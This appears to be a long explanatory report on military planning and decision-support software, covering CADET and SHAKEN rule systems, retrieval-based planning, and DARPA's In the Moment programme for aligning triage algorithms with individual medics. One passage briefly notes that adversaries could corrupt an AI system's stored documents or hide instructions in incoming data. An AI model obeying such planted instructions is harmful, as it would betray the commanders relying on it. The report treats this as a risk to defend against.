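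The officers had most trouble defining ordinary military words. Software can't reason about a "flank", "sufficient force" or "overwhelm" until someone defines the term using coordinates, distances or quantities. A rule that rewards attacks on the enemy's flank must specify which way the enemy is facing, how far round the attackers must go, and where the flank of a scattered force ends. Officers can usually point to a flank on a map, but most have never had to say at what angle the front becomes the side. SHAKEN helped them enter definitions but gave them little help in working them out. Newer software still struggles with spatial reasoning. A US brigade that used AI in a training exercise in April 2026 did not use it to develop courses of action because language models "don't really understand three-dimensional space", its representative told Breaking Defense (2026).

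Errors in logic were harder to notice. One officer wanted a rule that rewarded plans containing no attack on a city, but he entered one that rewarded any attack somewhere other than a city. Under his rule, a plan that attacks both a city and a nearby hill earns credit for the hill. SHAKEN's reports listed the parts of a plan that had triggered each rule, so a careful reader might have caught the mistake there, but not from the score alone.

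The officers nevertheless thought that such a tool could become very useful for working through tedious details and double-checking plans when commanders are tired or short of time. The system was far from ready. Entering a plan took one to two hours, and the officers wanted it to take 15 minutes. Barker and colleagues also estimated that the system would need a few hundred patterns and special cases before it showed commanders anything they couldn't quickly see for themselves. At the trial's pace of four a day, two officers would need about 75 days to write 300. An army could easily spare two officers for that long, but the 75 days don't include testing each rule on a range of plans and finding the ones that, like the rule about cities, do not mean what their author intended.

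### How CADET filled in a plan

CADET, which a contractor began developing with US Army funding in 1996, left the main idea of a plan to the commander. Kott, Budd and colleagues (2016), in *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations*, explain that a commander normally gives the staff a sketch and a short statement containing two to 20 broad tasks, such as an attack along a certain route to destroy an enemy battalion. Three or four staff officers then spend two to eight hours working out who does what and when, which for a division means coordinating some 12,000 soldiers. CADET did this in about 20 seconds on a laptop, producing up to 500 tasks with routes, timings, supplies and expected losses.

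Each type of task had its own expansion rule, which broke the task into smaller ones. To lay a minefield with artillery, for example, CADET looked for a suitable artillery unit and checked whether it was within range. If not, it added a move. If the unit was short of fuel or ammunition, it added a resupply before the move. It then estimated how long the firing would take:

duration = (rounds per aiming point × aiming points) ÷ (guns × rounds per gun per minute)

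With invented figures of 24 rounds at each of four aiming points, and six guns each firing two rounds a minute, the firing takes 96 ÷ 12 = 8 minutes. CADET added tasks in small batches, usually 10 to 20 at a time, and scheduled each batch before adding the next. This mattered because the parts of a plan affect one another. A longer route uses more fuel, for example, and a unit that arrives after the enemy may need to do something quite different than if it had arrived first.

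CADET planned for the enemy's response as army staffs already did, by considering an action, the enemy's reaction and a counteraction. Suppose one friendly brigade is to pass through another's lines and then attack. Both brigades are exposed to artillery while they are crowded together. If the enemy has guns within range, CADET's rules add an enemy bombardment to the plan. The bombardment triggers rules that assign friendly units to find the enemy guns and fire on them. CADET did not work out how the enemy would respond to the counteraction. Kott and colleagues found that going further added detail without making plans more useful, because each additional step depended on earlier guesses that might be wrong.

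*Toward a Research Agenda in Adversarial Reasoning* (Kott and Ownby, 2015) calls CADET's apparent foresight about the enemy "largely an illusion", although the judges who later graded its plans never felt that it had neglected the enemy. CADET worked backwards from the main events in the commander's outline and attached stored reactions to them, without comparing different ways the battle might develop. If the enemy saw that a stored reaction would be foolish in the circumstances and did something else, a large part of the plan would be wrong. CADET also could not reason about deception, fear, or how confusion spreads through a headquarters.

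### Why CADET left problems for the user

Sometimes CADET could not make a plan work, for example because a unit would run out of ammunition or two tasks needed the same guns at the same time. It usually marked the problem, finished the rest of the plan and left the user to decide what to do. Many other planning programs instead go back and try other choices until they find a combination that breaks no rules.

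Kott and colleagues chose this design because officers often found solutions that depended on details outside the knowledge base, such as whether a neighbouring unit could lend ammunition. Officers could also decide that an objective justified a risk the rules would not allow. They made these decisions best when they could see the whole plan. Sometimes the right answer was to change the commander's outline, which CADET had no authority to do.

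This is a sensible way to preserve human judgement, because the software does the calculations and a person decides whether breaking a limit is acceptable. But it relies on the software flagging the important problems. CADET could flag a shortage of ammunition because it had a rule about ammunition, but it would not flag a plan that was sure to fail for a reason its rules didn't cover.

### The blind comparison

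To compare CADET with human staffs, Kott and colleagues took five plans for brigade attacks from past US Army exercises and had CADET produce its own version from each original outline. A retired officer edited CADET's versions, changing or deleting no more than 2 or 3 per cent of the entries. Nine judges, mostly serving colonels and lieutenant colonels, graded the plans without knowing how each was made. Each judge saw four plans, each from a different scenario.

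The researchers also tested whether a plan's appearance affected its grades. They gave some human plans the tidy, uniform style of computer output, and added spelling mistakes and inconsistent abbreviations to some of CADET's plans. The judges graded correctness and completeness from 1 to 10, with 5 meaning typical quality for an army plan, and compared each plan with those they usually saw.

CADET's plans averaged 4.2 and the human plans 4.4. *Coalition-based Planning of Military Operations* (Ground, Kott and Budd, 2016) reports that CADET won two scenarios, lost two and drew one. The difference in averages was not statistically significant, but that does not prove the plans were equally good. Nine judges graded four plans each, giving 36 grades, or about 18 for each side, and the grades varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 2. By a rough calculation, CADET's true average could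 have been anywhere from about one and a half points below the human staffs' average to about a point above it.

Disguising the plans affected their grades more than whether CADET or a staff had written them. In their original styles, CADET's plans averaged 4.4 and the human plans 3.9. Since the human plans averaged 4.4 overall, those rewritten in a machine-like style must have averaged close to 5, assuming each version received a similar number of grades. The human plans therefore scored about a point higher with better spelling and a neater layout. With so few grades, this could be chance, but it suggests that the judges were partly grading presentation.

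CADET's clearest advantage was speed. Each of its plans took about 0.4 person-hours, almost all of it for the retired officer's review, compared with 16 for a human staff, which makes it 40 times faster. This ratio is uncertain. Nobody had recorded how long the original staffs took, so the researchers relied on estimates from people who knew similar exercises. They also left out the time needed to enter the commander's sketch, reasoning that a modern headquarters would receive it in digital form. Entering a plan in SHAKEN took one to two hours. If CADET needed as long, its total would be 1.4 to 2.4 person-hours, which would still be about seven to 11 times faster than a human staff.

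In a separate trial at Fort Leavenworth, eight officers planned by hand while another eight used CADET and other aids. The teams produced plans of similar quality, but the team with the software finished much sooner. Rasch, Kott and Forbus (2002) concluded in *AI on the Battlefield* that the experiment dispelled fears that such tools would harm the creative side of command, and that the technology was suitable for use in the near future. One team on each side is too little evidence for these conclusions, since the teams may have differed in ability. Kott and colleagues suggest that officers with more time could explore more unusual plans, which is plausible but would need a separate test.

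All these comparisons measured judges' opinions of written plans, which may differ from how the plans would perform in battle. CADET also had a built-in advantage with such judges. Its developers started with a published formula for estimating casualties, but the results did not match what users expected, so they changed the formula until it agreed with panels of officers. If officers in general were wrong about casualties, CADET would have copied the error and the judges would probably have approved of it. More recent tests have a similar limit. In one US Air Force experiment, the best machine-generated options were 97 per cent "viable" and tactically valid, against 48 per cent for human ones, according to Breaking Defense (2026), but the options were not tried against an enemy.

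### Did the officers understand the plans?

The blind comparison also did not test whether the officers who used CADET understood its plans. CADET presented its results in a synchronisation matrix, a large table with time periods across the top and functions such as manoeuvre, supply and intelligence down the side. Army staffs often draw these tables, but the researchers' observations suggest that many users struggled to understand the ones CADET produced.

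Kott and colleagues suspect that the matrix works well only as shorthand for the writer's own thinking. An officer who has spent four hours on a plan needs only a few words in a box to remember why a battalion waits at a river, but someone who receives the finished matrix gets those words without the reasons. CADET's matrices were also unusually large and detailed. Some judges, who did not know that a computer had written them, complained that staff officers were wasting time on such detail.

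CADET let users follow its reasoning by expanding the plan about 10 tasks at a time and making changes as they went along. Most did this only a few times. Once they were familiar with the system and confident in its conclusions, they had it produce the whole plan at once. It can be reasonable to stop checking a familiar tool, but a few good plans are weak evidence of how well the rules will handle an unusual situation. Officers who haven't followed the reasoning will also find it harder to recognise when a situation is unusual.

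The captain in the brigade headquarters could not read the rules behind 500 tasks in ten minutes, so a short explanation of the few choices the plan depends on would be more useful than access to every rule.

### What the larger DARPA evaluation found

DARPA also had outside evaluators test the tools on a larger scale. In *Evaluating Expert-authored Rules for Military Reasoning*, Pool, Murray and colleagues (2003) assessed how well experts' rules were constructed and how well they criticised courses of action. They reported both strengths and weaknesses, and described getting complex rules from people untrained in logic as challenging.

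Experts wrote rules slowly with KRAKEN, another tool in the programme, which the company Cycorp had developed to let them add to its very large knowledge base of everyday facts. In the first year, four molecular biologists wrote three mediocre rules in several weeks. In the second, two military experts wrote 10 better ones in five days, according to Matthews. The same pair entered facts about plans, such as which unit had which task, at nearly 11 an hour. Describing a particular plan was therefore fairly easy, and most of the difficulty lay in stating what makes plans good or bad in general.

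Most officers would take one of the 10 rules for granted: if two battalions of an enemy brigade are under attack, then the brigade is under attack. The formal version has 11 conditions, one of which is repeated where it apparently should have referred to the second attack. The English summary that Cycorp printed above the rule reverses the units, putting two brigades inside one battalion. The error in the summary is harmless here, but a commander who had to rely on it would be checking a different rule from the one in the system.

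Another rule flags any plan that leaves an enemy unit without a friendly unit to attack it. This would catch the mistake if a planner had forgotten an enemy battalion, but it would also flag the plan if a commander had deliberately bypassed that battalion to reach something more important. To prevent this, someone would have to add an exception for bypassing, and then further exceptions for cases in which bypassing is dangerous.

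Part of the problem, according to Kerry Hines, a retired lieutenant colonel who helped to write these rules, was that military principles are usually "expressed in platitudes", such as achieving surprise or concentrating overwhelming force at the decisive point. To turn them into rules, he and his colleague had to invent something measurable for each. He also found that a standalone rule needed more conditions than anyone could list or verify. Experts avoid this by asking questions in order. By the time they consider whether a hill offers a good view, they have already established that it is within range and that the weather is clear, so they don't have to restate those conditions.

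Cycorp responded in the third year with a tool for drawing flowcharts of questions, in which each answer led to the next question and carried forward what the expert had already established. Officers found this more natural. Three of them completed most of a chart for judging observation (what each side could see from the terrain) in six sessions over two weeks. A Cycorp ontologist still had to add some boxes, especially where one officer's work joined another's. The officers also arranged the same analysis in different ways, and Matthews warns that one expert might not be able to tell whether another's chart was wrong or only different.

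### Why the rules cost so much to maintain

Steven Bankes wrote *Future Military Applications for Knowledge Engineering* (Bankes, 1985), a survey for the research organisation RAND, well before these trials. He noted that nobody knew how the cost of such systems would rise with their size, and that their errors might be harder to find than those in ordinary software. He recommended developing the systems gradually and using them to assist people rather than replace them.

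CADET's expansion rules took more work to write and maintain than any other part of its knowledge base, because many of them combined geography, timing and the condition of several units. Kott and colleagues knew that tactics change during a war and that commanders differ in style, so they gave users a point-and-click tool for changing the knowledge base in the field. The tool could handle perhaps most types of task, but not all. It also made the rules harder to control, because two brigades that edit their rules separately can get different plans from the same sketch, and a staff that changes a rule under pressure may not have time to find out what else the change affects.

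New equipment also required new rules. Ground and colleagues report that CADET first used flat rates for aircraft timing and fuel. They later worked with an army laboratory to break drone flights into preparation, launch, positioning and recovery. The experts they consulted disagreed about what the drones were for. Older officers expected commanders to use them mainly to confirm what they already suspected, while younger officers relied on them as a main source of intelligence. A rule based only on the older officers' experience would have been out of date once the younger ones took over.

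The extra detail did help, because planners tended to forget the time that drones spend on refuelling and maintenance. Suppose a drone takes an hour to reach its target, watches for three hours, takes an hour to return and then needs two hours on the ground. It watches for three hours in every seven, so continuous coverage takes three drones. A planner who forgets the time on the ground will think that two are enough. Rules suit this sort of knowledge because the quantities are measurable, the reasoning stays the same from one battle to the next, and people under pressure often get it wrong.

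The terms also needed maintenance. When a commander orders two attacks to start together, one officer may think the units should set off at the same time, and another that they should meet the enemy at the same time. CADET's developers asked users what they meant and stored a reference point for each type of task. They expected officers from other countries to interpret the terms differently, so a coalition would have to go through the definitions again.

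Hand-written rules worked best for limited, stable and measurable parts of planning. They took more work the more a decision depended on a commander's experience, because such decisions involve vague terms and many exceptions.

One way to reduce the work is to have experts supply examples and let software infer the rule. Russ (2003), in *Rule Induction for Knowledge Acquisition in RKF*, proposed this after military experts using KRAKEN had managed only about five to seven rules each. Russ tested the idea by giving a program examples of roads that military vehicles could and could not use. The correct rule was that a road needs a hard surface and a width of at least four metres. The program found both conditions but added a maximum width of six metres, because no road in its examples was wider. A further step corrected the mistake by removing any condition that made no difference to the examples.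 An officer would also have spotted this mistake immediately, but might miss a similar one in a rule about something less familiar.

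## How do newer systems learn from documents, examples and individual decision-makers?

Armies had already written down much of what SHAKEN and CADET needed, in manuals, standing orders and reports on past operations, but people had to translate it into logic before the software could use it. A language model can use the text directly. Other newer methods learn from records of experts' choices, or from one person's answers to a series of dilemmas, so nobody has to state a rule.

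### Searching doctrine and past reports

Newer systems usually draw on documents through a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Software cuts the documents into short passages, and a model turns each passage into a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. When an officer asks a question, the software converts it in the same way and finds the passages whose numbers are closest. A language model then drafts an answer or a plan from those passages. An army can update the system by replacing a document, without retraining the model.

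Suppose the captain asks what a halted column with widely spaced trucks usually means. The search might return a manual's paragraph on artillery resupply and a report from a unit that once mistook a fuel stop for an artillery position, both of which the captain can open. But the wording of the question affects the results. If the captain asks how to strike an artillery position, the closest passages will be about striking artillery, and the report on the fuel stop may not appear. The answer would then cite genuine doctrine but rely on the unchecked assumption that the column is an artillery position.

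*A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* describes a search layer of this kind over a vetted collection of doctrine and technical specifications. Each recommendation would link to its sources, and a person would have to approve anything that affected weapons. The design has no prototype. The paper acknowledges that an enemy could corrupt the stored documents or hide instructions in incoming data. It also acknowledges that AI agents make more mistakes as tasks get longer, which is a problem for long tasks such as planning a brigade attack.

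The Brazilian researchers suggest testing a future prototype in a simulated joint exercise. They would measure how much time it saves, how closely its recommendations match courses of action written by experts, and what share of its recommendations have a complete chain of evidence. They would also measure how often attacks on the software succeed, how long people take to approve its advice, and how often they overrule it.

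Some of these measures would be hard to interpret. If experts list four acceptable plans and the system proposes five, three of which are on the list, 60 per cent of its proposals match and it has found 75 per cent of the experts' plans. The other two proposals count as errors even if one is a good idea that the experts missed. Similarly, if officers rarely overrule the system, its advice may be good or they may have stopped reading it.

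### Learning from what experts chose

Russ's program inferred a rule about roads from examples that someone had already labelled. In *Apprenticeship Scheduling* (2016), Matthew Gombolay, Julie Shah and colleagues at MIT instead recorded experts making decisions. One task was defending a ship against incoming missiles, which requires repeatedly deciding which threat to deal with next. Experts can often do this well without being able to explain how.

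The method treats each decision as a set of comparisons. If five missiles are approaching and the expert chooses to deal with the third, the expert has in effect ranked it above the other four. The software records how the chosen missile differs from each of the others, for example in time to impact. It then learns to predict which of any two missiles the expert would deal with first, and whether the expert would act now or wait. In a new attack, it compares every missile with every other and picks the one with the highest total score. Because one decision in this example yields four comparisons, a fairly small number of recorded games can supply a lot of training data.

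This captures some tacit knowledge, but only the part that depends on recorded facts. Suppose an expert ignored a missile because another ship had said over the radio that it would shoot it down. If the recording left out the radio, the software would learn the wrong lesson. The software would also copy the experts' mistakes. In later work, the MIT group used the learned choices only as a starting point for an optimisation program, which determined the final answer. The program found the best solution up to 9.5 times faster than a leading optimiser.

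An optimiser needs an agreed measure of success, such as the number of missiles that get through. Many command decisions have no such measure because experienced people want different outcomes from them.

### DARPA's In the Moment programme

In 2022, DARPA announced In the Moment, a program to build algorithms for decisions on which trusted experts disagree. DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022) traces the idea to medical imaging, where radiologists often disagree about exactly where an organ or a diseased area ends. No single outline is correct, so researchers check whether a computer's outline falls within the range of the radiologists' outlines. DARPA wanted to assess algorithms' decisions in the same way, starting with battlefield triage, where a medic decides which casualties to treat first.

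DARPA's formal call for proposals, *In the Moment (ITM)* (2022), describes two possible uses. Soldiers with little medical training could use an algorithm modelled on a group of highly experienced medics. The commander of a combat hospital could use one tuned to his or her own way of deciding, and would probably be held responsible for what it did. DARPA wanted people to be able to retune the algorithms, because rules of engagement and commanders' intentions change, sometimes during an operation.

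In the Moment researchers put dilemmas to a person and use the answers to estimate their decision-maker attributes. According to DARPA's *HR0011SB20254-10 Predictive Architectures for Decision-Making (PPADM) Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), these attributes shape an expert's decisions "outside of their competence and expertise". They include values, how much information someone wants before deciding, and how someone handles uncertainty. The programme therefore tries to capture what distinguishes one competent medic from another. The algorithms get their medical knowledge elsewhere, mainly from documents.

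Which attributes matter is still unsettled. Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, published 62 triage dilemmas covering six:

- protocol focus, or sticking to the rules even when that seems wasteful
- fairness, or treating people alike whatever their group, identity or past actions
- risk aversion, or preferring an action with a narrower range of possible results
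- continuing care, or staying with current patients rather than switching to new ones
- moral desert, or favouring patients who behaved well or were not to blame for their injuries
- utilitarianism, or doing the most good for the group as a whole

Later tests with military medics used a different list, which included loyalty to one's own unit and concern for personal safety. DARPA told bidders in 2025 that there was no standard set, and that "we need to understand what to align to". More than three years after announcing the programme, DARPA was still treating its central assumption as a hypothesis. In an August 2025 *SBIR* notice, a call for research by small businesses, it asked bidders to test whether such attributes can be identified and measured at all, and whether they are meaningfully linked to decisions.

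### The injured thief and the person who tried to stop him

*ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates the method with a dilemma in which a car has injured two people, a thief and someone who had tried to stop him. The thief's injuries are more serious, and the decision-maker must choose whom to treat first.

The researchers gave this dilemma to Mistral 7B, a small language model, in two versions that differed only in their instructions. In the baseline version, they asked only for the most appropriate choice, and the model chose the thief because his injuries were worse. In the other version, they added instructions to decide as someone with a high regard for moral desert would. The model then chose the person who had tried to stop the thief, on the grounds that this person had more "moral merit".

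Across all the moral-desert dilemmas, the model with instructions picked the option that matched the requested setting 83 per cent of the time. The baseline scored 50 per cent, as a model that gives the same answer at both settings would be expected to, because one option is correct for the high setting and the other for the low. On risk aversion, the model with instructions scored only 56 per cent. The eight risk-aversion dilemmas were apparently each tested at both settings, so this is probably nine correct answers out of 16, one more than the baseline.

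To make the method more reliable, Hu and colleagues had earlier asked the model ten times, five with instructions for a high setting and five for a low one. If the target is high fairness, an option gains a vote each time the model chooses it under the "high" instructions and loses one each time the model chooses it under the "low" instructions. An option chosen four times under "high" and once under "low" scores 3. This raised accuracy on low settings from 76 to 86 per cent with one version of the Llama 2 model, but lowered accuracy on high settings to below 50 per cent with another model, Falcon.

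The voting also makes the software's explanations less useful. Hu and colleagues' system decides by counting the votes of ten runs, but it shows the user the reasoning from only one, selected at random from those that reached the winning answer. A medic who found that reasoning sensible would not have checked how the system reached its decision.

All these scores measure agreement with labels that researchers assigned. The researcher who wrote each dilemma decided which answer was "fair" or "risk-averse", and at least one colleague reviewed the label. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *DecisionFlow*, reported frequent alignment errors in the 62 dilemmas and built a revised set of 200. Their method has a model list the relevant factors, weight them and discard the minor ones before scoring each option. With GPT-4o, it picked the right option for 90.5 per cent of high settings but only 68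 per cent of low ones. Other prompting methods left a larger gap. On this evidence, these methods would tend to imitate a medic who cares a great deal about moral desert better than one who cares little about it, although newer models may have narrowed the difference.

Some of the dilemmas have a right answer, at least in law. Under the First Geneva Convention, wounded soldiers may be prioritised for treatment only for urgent medical reasons. A medic who treated a lightly wounded comrade before a badly wounded enemy would break that rule, and so would an algorithm that copied the medic's preference for comrades. Someone must therefore decide which attributes are acceptable before tuning a system to them. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) identifies this problem for all models of this kind.

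### From a person's answers to an alignment score

Tuning a system to a real medic is harder than setting an attribute to "high" or "low". *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* (Cohn, Bixler and colleagues, 2025) describes each attribute as a probability distribution, which records how strongly a person tends to express it and how much that varies. The researchers' early analysis suggested that an accurate profile takes 30 to 50 dilemmas per person for each scenario. They used fewer and smoothed the answers into a curve with a statistical method. This fills the gaps between answers, but it cannot show what the person would have done in a kind of dilemma they were never given.

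The algorithm then has to choose as the profile suggests. *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, by the DARPA contractor Kitware, describes a method in which a language model is given some worked triage examples and rates how strongly each option expresses an attribute. A simple calculation, not the model, then picks the option whose rating is nearest the profile's target value. Suppose a medic's profile puts moral desert at 0.8, and the model rates treating the thief first at 0.2 and treating the other person first at 0.9 (all three numbers are invented). The distances from the target are 0.6 and 0.1, so the system chooses to treat the other person first.

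A user can question these ratings, but the thief's worse injuries affect the calculation only if the profile includes an attribute that reflects them. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025), which describes the method in more detail, tested it on two public datasets because no suitable benchmark existed. One dataset contained conversations labelled with moral rules of thumb and had little to do with combat medicine.

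The last step is the alignment score, which measures how closely the algorithm resembles the person. DARPA suggested a scale from 0 to 1 and left the details to contractors. Cohn and colleagues use the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares two distributions, P for the person and Q for the algorithm:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m)

Here p and q are the probabilities of each outcome and m is their average. With these logarithms, the result is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. In a simplified case with two outcomes, if a medic chooses to save the larger group in 80 of 100 dilemmas and an algorithm does so in 50, the divergence is about 0.07. If the algorithm also chose the larger group in 80, the divergence would be zero.

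Yet an algorithm can get a perfect score of this kind and still often disagree with the medic. Both made an exception in 20 of the 100 dilemmas, but not necessarily the same 20. If none were the same, they disagreed in 40. DARPA's call for proposals asked for algorithms that show a person's attributes in the same contexts as that person does, and comparing overall distributions cannot establish this.

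### Did military medics trust the matched algorithm?

DARPA defined trust as a person's willingness to delegate a difficult decision to an algorithm. In its planned test, triage professionals would compare decisions made by a matched algorithm, a baseline algorithm without the person's attributes, and an experienced human. They would not know which was which. The preliminary goal was for them to prefer the matched algorithm to the baseline 60 per cent of the time in the first phase and 85 per cent in the second.

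The main military results come from *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, a presentation by McVay, de Visser and colleagues on the programme's evaluation team. They recruited 75 people from the Virginia Air National Guard and the US Army's 25th Infantry Division, mostly combat medics, and analysed results from 64. Each participant worked through dilemmas involving four attributes: merit, loyalty to one's own unit, personal safety, and whether to search for more casualties or stay with current ones. Participants then rated their trust in several decision-makers, some chosen to resemble them and others to differ from them as much as possible.

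Medics put more trust in decision-makers that resembled them, but the relationship was weak. The correlation between alignment and trust was 0.22 for single attributes (p = .002) and 0.23 for several attributes together (p < .001). Squaring these figures shows that alignment accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation in trust. DARPA's call for proposals had described correlations from 0.25 to 0.4 as medium for trust measures, although it planned to use a slightly different statistic. The study also deliberately included very poor matches, which usually makes a correlation easier to find.

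The results for delegation were stronger. A one-point rise in the alignment score multiplied the odds of choosing the matched algorithm over the baseline by 2.75 (p < .001). For someone otherwise equally likely to choose either, that would raise the chance of choosing the matched one from 50 to about 73 per cent. "Delegators" chose the matched algorithm in 85 per cent of forced choices, which equals DARPA's goal for the second phase. McVay and colleagues report that figure only for delegators, a label that presumably excludes people unwilling to hand over the decision. If so, it shows which algorithm willing people preferred, but not how many medics would delegate to one.

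Participants also did triage in virtual reality, where they could move around and treat casualties in any order. Their answers to the written dilemmas predicted some of what they did there, including whom they treated and evacuated first. This is evidence that the profiles reflect more than how people answer questionnaires, though the presentation gives no effect sizes.

In October 2025, Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) ran trials with DARPA's methods at Colchester and Brize Norton. *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, Dstl's March 2026 account, describes how participants reviewed the decisions of a "medic" and said whether they would delegate to it. They learned only afterwards that the medic was an AI. The account does not include results.

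Hiding the source prevents a general liking or dislike of machines from distorting the comparison. But a hospital commander who deployed such a system would know it was a machine, and earlier experiments found conflicting evidence on whether knowing this makes people more or less willing to delegate. A blinded trial measures how much people trust a pattern of decisions, which may differ from how much they would trust the software that produced it.

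### The same effect in people with no medical training

Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025) recruited 263 civilians online, none with medical or triage training, for *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*. Participants made choices in four triage scenarios. They then saw a synthetic decision-maker make either the same choice or the opposite one in a similar scenario. Some could read an explanation by pressing a button, some saw it automatically, and the rest got none.

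The odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as great when the decision-maker's choice matched the participant's own (p = .02). For example, if half of participants rated their trust above a given level after a mismatch, about 65 per cent would do so after a match. Trust was lower without an explanation, but the difference was not statistically significant (odds ratio 0.64, p = .10). Smith and colleagues suggest that explanations work best when the user already agrees with the AI, but they found no significant combined effect of explanation and agreement.

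Participants answered questions about both the decision-maker's trustworthiness and how well it matched their own approach. If the trust rating combined both kinds of answer, part of the link between agreement and trust was built into the measure. The study is still valuable because its participants were novices who had little basis for knowing whether a triage decision was sound, yet they trusted the decision-maker more when it agreed with them.

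### Does resemblance make a decision good?

None of these studies measured whether the matched algorithm made better decisions. DARPA chose dilemmas without an agreed answer because it could not score them in the usual way. But some answers can still be worse than others. Two experienced medics, for example, might defend different choices and both reject a third.

An algorithm's resemblance to a person can be evidence of quality if that person is good at the job. DARPA's first example relied on this, because the algorithm would have copied a carefully chosen group of medics. The second phase aimed to match a single trusted person, who was also the judge in the trust tests. An algorithm that resembles its user will tend to repeat the user's mistakes, and the user will find them reasonable. This makes it less useful as a second opinion than someone who makes different mistakes.

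Sensible delegation also depends on more than shared values. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that people should weigh those values against how accurately the system understands the situation and which actions are open to it. An algorithm could share a medic's priorities perfectly and still let a patient die because it misread a wound. An algorithm that matched those priorities less closely but read wounds more accurately might serve the medic's values better. The paper concludes that trusting a system with every possible problem would require near-perfect alignment and complete trust in its knowledge.

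A profile is closer to a tendency than a judgement. A medic with a high regard for moral desert would probably still treat the thief first after learning that the thief will die within five minutes and the other patient can safely wait an hour. The profile might not predict this unless earlier dilemmas had tested how much extra risk to the thief the medic would accept.

Cohn and colleagues anticipate this kind of objection. They describe a medic who wants to save as many people as possible. The medic begins with patients likely to survive, then turns to the most critical ones once enough lives are safe. In their view, the medic's behaviour changes but the underlying value stays the same. That is plausible, but the medic still has to judge when enough lives are safe. A system given many more dilemmas might learn to predict this change too. It would then better forecast the medic's decision,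 but the medic would not have looked at these particular patients.

### Delegation without a person in the loop

Kitware reports that the programme's second phase began in April 2025, covers cyber defence as well as medicine, and aims at "human-off-the-loop" delegation, in which no person reviews each decision. DARPA's documents confirm that this was the aim from the start. The 2022 call for proposals sought algorithms that could take on such responsibilities, and it excluded approaches that needed a person in or on the loop to make the difficult decisions. DARPA's *When Should Machines Decide?* (2024) describes the goal as algorithms "trusted to independently make decisions in difficult domains". The August 2025 research notice describes future systems that work "with, for, or in place of human decision-makers".

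In this form, In the Moment is not decision support, because no person makes the decision after receiving advice. It resembles Devitt's advance control directives but gives the commander less control, because the commander has not approved a list of conditions and limits. A profile extends the commander's answers in some dilemmas to others that the commander may never have considered. The hospital commander in DARPA's example would probably still be held responsible for the result.

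Off-the-loop triage may be justified when the alternative is no triage. A soldier with basic first-aid training and ten casualties to treat may do better following an algorithm modelled on good medics than guessing. It is harder to justify when a qualified person is present and has time to assess the casualties.

The same technology could also support such a person. McVay and colleagues list, as a possible research direction, agents that help decision-makers understand the trade-offs between courses of action. Software for the captain in the brigade headquarters could run several profiles instead of one. It might show that a cautious commander would keep watching the vehicles while an aggressive one would strike, and that the difference depends on how each weighs the chance that villagers are in the trucks. The captain would then know to ask the drone crew whether they can see villagers in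 the trucks.

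## Which parts of military expertise are hard to capture or go out of date?

Experts leave a lot out even when they try to pass on everything. The philosopher Michael Polanyi, who popularised the idea of tacit knowledge in the mid-twentieth century, argued that people know more than they can put into words. For example, someone can recognise a friend's face in a crowd without being able to say which features they recognised. If the absent major recognises an artillery column in the same way, then when asked how, the major may give a rule they don't actually use.

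### How experienced commanders decide

In 1985, the US Army paid the psychologist Gary Klein's company to study how experts decide under extreme time pressure, partly to guide the design of future decision aids. For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) interviewed 26 firefighters, who averaged 23 years' experience, about difficult incidents and identified 156 points at which a commander could have chosen differently.

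Commanders weighed options against each other in fewer than 12 per cent of cases, although the researchers had expected them to compare two at a time. In over 80 per cent of cases, they recognised a familiar kind of situation and took the action that usually goes with it, often without feeling that they had made a decision.

Klein and his colleagues called this a recognition-primed decision. A commander who recognises the situation knows which goals are realistic, what to watch for, what should happen next and which responses usually work. If there is time, the commander imagines carrying out one response, then uses it, adjusts it or moves on to the next.

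One commander had to rescue a semi-conscious woman hanging face down from the supports of a motorway sign. He pictured his crew fitting the standard harness and realised that they would have to turn her over to fasten it at the front, which would endanger everyone. He rejected a second type of strap for the same reason, then thought of the belts that firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders. All this took less than a minute. The belt was too big, and she slipped through it into the arms of a crew below. He realised only afterwards that he could have used a rope. Considering one option at a time is a quick way to find something that should work, but it may not be the best option.

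The study relied on the firefighters' memories, and the interviewers sometimes had to suggest the alternatives themselves. It also didn't test whether a slower method would have led to better decisions.

Recognition is the hardest part of expertise to capture. Klein and colleagues give the example of a rule to remove firefighters who are in danger, which is correct but useless to anyone who cannot recognise the danger. A roof weakened by fire feels spongy underfoot, but all roofs can feel spongy to a novice, and the researchers saw no way to describe the difference.

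In another case, a firefighter led his men into a burning house and sprayed what looked like the source of the fire. The water had little effect, and the house grew very hot and very quiet. He ordered everyone out without knowing why, and within a minute the floor collapsed, because the fire was in the basement. He credited a sixth sense. The researchers think he had noticed that the heat, the quiet and the effect of the water did not fit the pattern of other fires.

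### What careful interviewing can recover

Experts can often explain more when asked about particular cases. Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), describe nurses who could spot life-threatening infections in newborn babies before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't say how. Researchers took them through specific incidents and found a range of cues, some of them new to the medical literature and a few the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. The findings became a training programme for new nurses. Klein and MacGregor developed a similar method for the army in *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making* (1988). It combines accounts of critical incidents with memory tasks.

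Some knowledge is tacit only because nobody has asked about it in the right way. But a novice who has read the best possible description of how a weak roof feels still has to walk on some roofs to learn that feel.

### Does war teach reliable intuition?

Daniel Kahneman studied errors in intuitive judgement, while Klein studied its successes. They expected to disagree, but both concluded that intuition becomes reliable only when the environment is regular enough that some cues reliably indicate what is happening or will happen next, and when people have had long practice with quick, clear feedback. How confident someone feels is a poor guide to whether they are right.

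Kahneman and Klein describe both warfare and poker as regular but very uncertain. Good moves raise the chance of success without guaranteeing it. War therefore partly meets the first condition, regularity, but often fails the second, the chance to learn from practice and feedback, because few officers fight many battles and the results can be slow and hard to interpret.

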